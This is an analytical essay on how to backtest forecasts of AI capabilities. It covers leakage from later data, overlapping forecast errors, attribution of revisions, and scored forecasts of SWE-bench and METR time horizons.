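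The short forecast distances help explain this. The three test groups together cover roughly the first nine months of 2024, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some test windows last only two months. The trend methods might well beat a forecast of no change over a year or more, but this backtest can't test that. It also can't test how well they work for reasoning models, since none of the 38 models is one.

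### Which inputs existed at the time

The splits exclude later models from each fit, but not later measurements of earlier models. The first two forecast dates fall around January and April 2024.

| Input | What the backtest used | Available at the first two forecast dates? |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | One date per model | Yes |
| Training compute | An estimate from parameter and token counts | Probably, for most of these models |
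| Benchmark scores | The leaderboard's second version | No |
| Principal component | Weights refitted for each split, from those same scores | No |
| Elo rating | One value per model | Not those values, unless the code replaced them |

MMLU-Pro came out in mid-2024, so the scores for 2023 models on a leaderboard that includes it were back-filled. Refitting the principal component at each split is good practice, but it excludes only later models from the fit. The weights still come from scores that nobody had at the first two forecast dates.

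The appendix gives each model a single Elo rating, and the paper doesn't describe recalculating it for earlier dates. The ratings for 2023 models therefore probably include votes cast after the forecast date, some of them in contests with newer models. Additional votes make a rating less noisy, so using these later ratings may have made Elo look like a better predictor than it was in early 2024, though the published material doesn't show by how much.

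The 38 models are also a selected group. Pimpale and colleagues dropped 13 of the 51 models listed in the appendix, including several from Mistral, because they had no published token count. They excluded these models from the backtest of every method, even those that use only release dates. The backtest therefore covers only models whose developers disclosed how much data they used, although the method's main purpose was to forecast closed models.

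Some of the scores also look wrong. On MATH Level 5, Qwen2 72B has 38%, but its successor Qwen2.5 72B has 1%, as does Gemma 2 27B. The cause is more likely a fault in reading the models' answers than a near-total loss of mathematical ability. Such low scores can't put a model on the frontier, but the S-curve uses all models, so it includes them.

The backtest is therefore pseudo-out-of-sample. It compares curve shapes and routes reasonably well, but its errors are not the ones a forecaster working in early 2024 would have made.

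### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues ran a single test and chose a difficult cutoff date for it, the start of September 2024. They call this date "maximally pessimistic" because it falls right at the introduction of reasoning models, which set every new capability record after the cutoff. They drew a straight line through the capabilities of frontier models up to that date and extended it over the following year. The line slightly underestimated the models that followed.

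A small miss on a hard date is encouraging for trend forecasts, but the early capability values on the line seem to come from the paper's single fit to all the data. Ho and colleagues don't describe refitting the data at the cutoff, and 17 of the 39 benchmarks they list came out after September 2024. Results from those benchmarks may have changed the line's slope.

A rough calculation shows why the slope matters. The best of their listed notable models available at the cutoff was the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a capability of 1.81. GPT-5 reached 2.65 in August 2025, so a no-change forecast would have been 0.84 too low. A line rising from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.55 units a year, the pace over the whole record, would have been about 0.2 too low. At 0.35 units a year, the pace before April 2024, it would have been about 0.4 too low. The data available in September 2024 might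 have supported either pace, or one in between.

The cutoff needs checking too. The graph's caption gives it as the start of September, but the text also refers to an October cutoff. OpenAI's o1-mini, whose full name includes the date 12 September 2024, has a capability of 2.16 in the paper's list. A fit with an October cutoff could include this model, which would probably make the slope steeper.

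Refitting the index on the 22 older benchmarks would be a simple improvement. The refitted index would still use some scores that testers obtained later, but it would exclude benchmarks that did not yet exist. Running the same forecast from every quarter of 2023 and 2024 would then show whether September 2024 was the hardest date.

### How error grows with distance

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) measured what happens as a method's reference data get older. It tested whether the way a model solves easy tasks predicts how well it will do on hard ones. A language model judge compared two correct solutions to the same task and picked the one it thought came from the more capable model. The researchers used reference models of known ability to convert these choices into an estimate of each new model's ability, then compared the estimate with the model's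 measured ability on harder tasks.

For eight models from early 2026 on science questions, the mean squared error was 0.25 when the reference models came from late 2025, 0.47 when they came from early 2025, and 10.39 when they came from 2023. The square roots of these figures are about 0.5, 0.7 and 3.2 units of ability. The last is larger than the gap of about 2.7 units between GPT-4 and the best of the early-2026 models on the study's scale.

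A simple baseline, which gave every new model the average ability of the late-2025 references, had an error of 0.45. This was slightly lower than the judge's error with references half a year older, so the newer data made up for the simpler method.

With references from late 2024 or early 2025, the error averaged 0.14 for models one half-year away and 0.59 for models two half-years away. Models older and newer than the references had similar errors at the same distance. This suggests that the method fails when models differ too much from its references, not only when they are better.

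These results cover one domain, one method and eight models per period. The judge also saw the new models' own solutions, so the test is more like estimating the ability of a newly released model than forecasting one that does not exist yet. Each task's difficulty was estimated from a single fit to models from all periods, so the test was not limited to data available at each forecast date. Forecasts made without seeing the new model would probably get worse with distance at a different rate, which a tester has to measure for each method.

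### Two more tests that train on earlier releases

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested BenchPress, a program that predicts missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. It describes each model by its general level and two other numbers. For each of 27 models, they trained the program only on models released earlier, gave it a few of that model's scores, and had it predict the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

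Part of that fall may be arithmetic, because revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. If each model's median includes these zeros and a model has 25 scores, revealing ten makes the median the third-smallest of the 15 real errors. The figures for one and five known scores are less affected.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the 27 models by release date and number of scores before looking at any errors, which guards against picking an easy period. However, they chose the prediction method only once, from 84 combinations tested on the full May 2026 table, rather than again at each past date. The leading combinations had almost identical errors, so this choice probably improved the results little. Using scores from May 2026 for 2025 models may matter more.

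They also found that recent training data helped. When they split the models into thirds by release date and predicted the newest third, training on the middle third gave smaller errors than training on the oldest third. This agrees with the saturation study, although the two studies used very different methods.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed. They fitted an S-curve by minimizing a smoothed pinball loss. They divided the Open LLM Leaderboard's models into four periods, ending in June, September and December 2024 and March 2025. Using a moving window, they fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next.

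One baseline ignores compute and gives the same limit for every model. On the later periods, the S-curve's pinball loss was about a fifth lower than this baseline's (0.00493 against 0.00623), and its average calibration error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6. A more flexible curve had almost the same loss as the S-curve, so using compute at all mattered more than the curve's exact shape.

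Coverage stayed within two points of the intended 98% on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. A two-point error would be large, though, because only 2% of models should exceed the limit, and at 96% coverage twice as many do. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more new models than expected exceeded the limit in the earliest test, which suggests that the limit itself was rising.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested the curve only within the range of compute that appeared in both periods. This avoids extrapolation but leaves out new models trained with more compute than before, which are often the ones forecasters care about. They later evaluated about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026. The old limits still held for the best scores on most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics.

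### Many forecast dates, one change of trend

Running the forecast again each month soon produces dozens of forecast errors, but they aren't independent because the forecast periods overlap. Forecasts made on 1 January and 1 February for 12 months ahead share 11 months of events, so both miss an unexpected event in June.

In a simple case, the loss of information is easy to calculate. Suppose each month brings an independent surprise and a forecast's error is the sum of the surprises over the next d months. Errors from forecast dates j months apart then have a correlation of 1 − j/d, up to j = d. For n monthly forecasts, the variance of the average error is approximately

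(V/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/d)] = dV/n, with j running from 1 to d − 1,

where V is the variance of one error. The average is therefore about as informative as an average of n/d independent errors. Thirty-six monthly forecasts at a distance of 12 months are worth about three. Clark and McCracken give a more general version of this correction, which adds the covariances between errors up to d − 1 periods apart, for use in tests of whether one method beats another.

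The correction deals with overlap, but a change of trend creates a further problem. Suppose progress speeds up once, from 8 to 15 points a year, and a tester makes a 12-month trend forecast in each of the 12 months before the change. A forecast made m months before the change will fall short by 7 × (12 − m)/12 points, which is 3.5 points at six months and about 6.4 at one month. The size of that one change determines all 12 errors, and it would also determine the roughly 52 errors from weekly forecasts.

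Adding benchmarks provides little independent evidence, since AI domains tend to advance together. Testing more methods provides none, because if five methods all miss the arrival of reasoning models, they have failed on the same event.

In the early-2025 results of *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, most of the error came from one event, the arrival of reasoning models. The judge put the mathematical ability of five of these models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for those five and 0.24 for the three new models without reasoning. Removing the reasoning text from the solutions reduced the error for the five only to 3.37.

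Another method in the study predicted ability from simple features of the solutions, such as their length. Its mean squared error averaged 116 over five half-years of mathematics results, about 70 times that of the baseline, which was a simple average. Almost all of this came from early 2025, when the error was 578. Without that half-year, the method did slightly better than the baseline, with an average error of 0.98 compared with 1.20.

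A tester should report the errors for each forecast date and repeat the calculation leaving out one major episode at a time. If leaving out one episode changes the ranking of methods, the number of forecast dates is a poor measure of how reliable that ranking is.

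## Measuring how much later data flattered the result

The effect of the later data is the difference in forecast errors between a rolling-origin run on as-of data and a run of the same method on final data. The final-data run takes little extra work, because the query for each past leaderboard only has to select models by release date and return their current values.

Everything except the inputs has to be the same in both runs, including the forecast dates, the forecast distances and the outcomes. If the tester scores one run against first-published values and the other against corrected ones, the comparison mixes the effect of the inputs with the effect of the scoring values. The rule for choosing a curve also stays the same, but it may lead to a different curve in each run. The tester should report it if this happens, because it means later data changed the method as well as the numbers.

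### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Scores are in doublings, so one extra point means a time horizon twice as long. In month 24, a forecaster wants to predict the best score in month 36.

| Model's release | First published score | Score in the final data |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Month 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Month 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Month 18 | 5 | 5.5, corrected after month 24 |
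| Month 23 | 7, published in month 26 | 7 |

The method is a least-squares line. With x for the month and y for the score, its forecast is

ȳ + b(36 − x̄), where b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)².

In month 24 the forecaster has four scores, with an average of 3.5 at an average month of 9. The scores rise by one point every six months. Month 36 is 27 months after month 9, so the forecast for month 36 is 3.5 + 27/6, or 8.0. The actual score that month is 9.0.

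| Data | Forecast | Error, doublings | Error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-of data | 8.0 | 1.0 too low | 2.0 |
| With the correction only | 8.8 | 0.2 too low | 1.15 |
| With the late model only | 9.2 | 0.2 too high | 1.13 |
| Final data | 9.5 | 0.5 too high | 1.4 |

The real forecaster was wrong by a factor of 2, while a backtest on final data would show an error of only about 1.4. The as-of line reaches 9.0 in month 42, six months late, and the final line reaches it in month 34, two months early.

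The line's error is about a quarter of the no-change forecast's in both runs. On as-of data, the no-change forecast is 5, which is four doublings too low. On final data it is 7, two doublings too low. Later data helped both methods, so the final-data test exaggerated the line's accuracy but not its relative advantage over the no-change forecast.

The final-data run can also look worse. If the outcome had been 8.2, the as-of forecast would have missed by 0.2 and the final-data forecast by 1.3. Stark and Croushore also found larger errors with final data for output growth in the early 1970s. The tester should therefore calculate the difference between the two errors at every forecast date, then average the differences.

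### Which change gets the credit

Together, the two changes raise the forecast by 1.5 doublings. If the tester makes the correction first, the correction adds 0.8 and the late model adds 0.7. In the opposite order, the late model adds 1.2 and the correction adds 0.3. The correction adds less in the second case because the month-18 score is no longer the last point on the line.

Neither order is the right one, so we can average over both, which gives about 0.6 for the correction and 0.9 for the late model. Game theorists call this average a Shapley value. Calculating it becomes laborious with more changes, since five changes have 120 possible orders and require 32 different runs. Reporting just two effects for each change takes fewer runs. The first is the effect of adding the change alone to the as-of data, and the second is the effect of removing it alone from the final data. For the correction,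 these are 0.8 and 0.3.

The tester should attribute changes in the forecast, not changes in the error, to the later data. In the example, adding the late model raises the forecast whether it is added before or after the correction. Adding it to the as-of data reduces the error from 1.0 to 0.2, but adding it after the correction increases the error from 0.2 to 0.5 because the forecast passes the true value.

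For AI data, the changes to test usually involve publication dates, corrected scores, new benchmark versions, re-measured scores, refitted indices and revised compute estimates. Some of these can't be tested separately. For example, when METR enlarged its set of tasks, it changed both the scale and each model's time horizon, so the tester should treat the new version as one change.

### The SWE-bench forecasts for 2026

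Forecasts published in advance contain no later data at all, and some of them are now old enough to score.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by the start of 2026 models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffold. (Their list of contributions gives 55% and 85%.) Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 when it released the model in November 2025. The same model scored about 74% on the leaderboard that the benchmark's maintainers run with a single simple scaffold.

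| Setup | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, early 2025 | Forecast | Public by January 2026 | Forecast's error | Error of a no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 33% | 54% | about 74% | 20 points too low | 41 points too low |
| Best scaffold | 62% | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high | 19 points too low |

The forecast was fairly good for the best setup and poor for the simple setup. Both forecasts beat a forecast of no change by a wide margin, which the paper's backtest could not have shown because its test periods were so short. The errors have opposite signs because the gap between the two setups nearly closed. Pimpale and colleagues expected it to be 33 points, and it was about 7. Newer models apparently depended much less on their scaffolds.

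The simple-scaffold result comes from the maintainers' scaffold, not the one in the paper. The paper's scaffold limits messages and tokens, which might lower the score, though probably not by 20 points.

The root mean squared error of the two live forecasts is about 15 points. The same method (release date through Elo) had an error of 9.5 points in the backtest. A larger error is unsurprising, since the live forecasts were made 11 months ahead and covered a benchmark that was not in the backtest. The two forecasts are also close to a single observation because they cover the same benchmark and month, so this comparison is not enough to determine how much of the difference came from later data in the backtest.

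### Forecasts of time horizons

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast what the longest AI time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

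That one estimate was weak evidence, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She also based her argument on the individual tasks. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She raised her guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that, by November, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the outcome so far is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below the March guess. December's models could still change this comparison, and so could using a different set of tasks, because the November figure comes from a set that did not exist when Cotra made either forecast.

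Cotra's January forecast also allows a comparison between the effect of a data revision and that of a judgement. The longest horizon at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's, at 289 minutes. METR raised it to 320 minutes two weeks later, which would have raised any forecast extrapolated from it by 11%. The choice of growth rate mattered far more. From a five-hour horizon in late November 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives about 18 hours at the end of 2026, while four months gives about 49. Cotra had seen the signs of a faster trend but allowed for them only partly, so better data on past scores would hardly have helped her.

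Forecasters also disagreed about whether the fast pace would last. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. A tenfold rise each year means a doubling every 3.6 months, and Faisal gives the same doubling time for the November update. The slowdown had therefore not appeared by November, but the forecast also covers 2027.

Another forecast failed within months. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, so even the low end is above the 2028 forecast.

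Expectations for 2025, by contrast, were too high. In the AI 2027 scenario, published that April, the best SWE-bench Verified score reached 85% by the end of August. A commenter in tdko's thread put the actual best score at about 75% that month, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. METR's estimates passed eight hours with a model released the following February.

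These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. People tend to write about an old forecast when it has gone badly wrong, so a collection of such posts will contain too many large misses. A fair count would start from a list of forecasts that someone compiled before the outcomes were known.

### A levelling curve that met its next data point

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted the curve

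h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

to 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025, where h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Growth along this curve is fastest at its inflection point and slows afterwards. The fit put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimize errors in the horizon itself, the measure used in the comparison, while METR minimized errors in the horizon's logarithm. Their curve also has an extra parameter, and they evaluated it on the same models they had fitted it to. They say the dataset is too small to do otherwise, and that they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

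The fitted curve still implies a prediction. Since σ(0) is one half, the ceiling is twice the height at the inflection point. tdko lists METR's first published horizons for the record-setting models on either side of June 2025 as 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4. The curve has to pass close to these values to have such a small error, so its ceiling must be roughly 3 hours to 3 hours 40 minutes.

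On 19 December 2025, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, on the original version of its scale. The paper is dated seven weeks later, but its data end with a model released five days before Opus 4.5. A query for the data available on the paper's date would therefore have returned a value well above the curve's ceiling. In February, METR published a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which makes it less likely that the Opus 4.5 value was a measurement error.

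This counts against that particular curve but leaves open whether growth will eventually level off. METR rejects logistic fits for a related reason. While growth still looks exponential, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. A much higher ceiling might therefore fit the data nearly as well, and we can't tell from the data when growth will slow.

Ge and colleagues also propose a more complicated model that multiplies a base component by a reasoning component, each of which levels off separately. It puts the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026 and stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so we can distinguish the two forecasts only with data from AI models released since then.

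So far the evidence favours continued growth. The doubling time of 3.6 months shows little sign of a plateau, although it may partly reflect models from before July. METR also assessed progress at Anthropic in November and found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 until then, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A better test would fit both curves to the data available at each forecast date and score both on errors in the logarithm.

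### The same forecasts judged on real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a different outcome and judges the forecasts much less favourably. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from capability scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

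A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace, which is far larger than any effect of data revisions discussed so far. A forecast of METR's time horizon could still be right, because METR measures self-contained tasks that a program can score, and it has long warned that agents do worse on messy work. Its November update is consistent with this warning. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Someone who used a time-horizon forecast to predict how much real research AI could do would have made a serious mistake, and a backtest scored only on time horizons would not reveal it.

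### What to report

Costa lists six things that a dated AI forecast should disclose. The table adapts them to a backtest.

| Costa's item | What to report for a backtest |
|---|---|
| Target, population and quantity estimated | The value or event forecast, the models that count, the forecast dates and the distances |
| Benchmark, version, history of its items and link between versions | The dated copy behind the inputs, the version behind the outcomes, and the slope and uncertainty of any link |
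| Model, scaffold, tools, judge and computing budget | The setup behind each score, with re-measured scores labelled |
| Joint observations and treatment of missing data | The number of models with both input and outcome at each forecast date, and the rule for the others |
| Provenance, dependence among sources and replication | Who produced the scores, and how many separate episodes the test covers |
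| Frozen protocol with proper scoring rules or interval coverage | The dated specification, every variant tried, the baselines, and errors on both as-of and final data |

Costa measures the independence of his sources by squaring each source's share of the results, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. His 71 quantitative results come from 16 named sources, but because most come from METR, the measure is 1.85, about what two equally represented sources would give.

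The last row is the most important one to require. If a report gives only the final-data error instead of both errors, readers have to guess how much the later data helped.

### Signs of a weak backtest

Readers can spot some weaknesses without rerunning the backtest. If it uses only one forecast date, the result may depend on that date. If the data table has release dates but no publication dates, the test almost certainly used scores that nobody had at the forecast date. A test that cites a live leaderboard without an access date may have the same problem, and nobody can repeat it.

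An error is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the invented example, the no-change forecast was wrong by a factor of 16, so being wrong by a factor of 2 is comparatively good.

Definitions that change midway are harder to spot. An event might count as "sixfold growth" in the methods and "a clear acceleration" in the results, or a series might switch from one benchmark version to the next without a link between the two. Comparing the stated definition with the events counted usually reveals the change. Unreported variants are the hardest to detect. An oddly specific choice, such as a window of 17 months or a threshold of 1.9, is a reason to ask what else the analyst tried and whether a dated specification exists.

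Readers should also check that the test used earlier data to predict later data. Fithian's re-estimated time horizons did better than METR's under cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a statistical model to part of the data and scores it on the rest. He used proper scoring rules and 228 tasks, so this is good evidence that his estimates describe the models' results better, but not about how well a trend through those estimates predicts later models.

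### When a partial reconstruction is good enough

Few testers will recover every old value. They can work out which missing ones matter, because a least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the scores. For a forecast at month x*, the weight on the score from month xᵢ is

wᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)(x* − x̄) / Σ(x − x̄)².

In the invented as-of data, the weights for months 0, 6, 12 and 18 are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. An error of 0.5 in the month-18 score moves the forecast by 0.8, while the same error in the month-6 score moves it by 0.1. Archive research is therefore most useful for the latest scores before each forecast date, then for the earliest ones.

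The weights add up to 1, so a revision that raises every score equally raises the forecast by the same amount. If the outcome is also on the revised scale, the error doesn't change. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28% to 47%. The part of that rise shared by all models would cancel out, so only differences in the rise between models would affect a backtest.

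If revisions are uneven, the tester can set a limit rᵢ on how far each lost value could plausibly be from today's. The forecast can then be wrong by at most Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ. With limits of 0.1 doublings on all four scores, that is 0.36 doublings, or a factor of about 1.3. The partial reconstruction is then good enough to rank two methods if one beats the other by a full doubling at most forecast dates, but not if they differ by only 0.2 doublings.

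Release dates often matter more than exact values. In the invented example, a tester who knew that the month-23 score came out in month 26, but had lost the original value for month 18, would get a forecast of 8.8 from today's data. That is closer to the true as-of forecast of 8.0 than the 9.5 forecast from the full final data.

Alarms need more care than trends because a small error in one archived score could change whether an alarm sounds. For example, this could happen if an indicator sounds at a rise of ten points and the reconstructed rise is 9.6. The tester should then report the alarm as undetermined at that date and score the backtest both with and without it.
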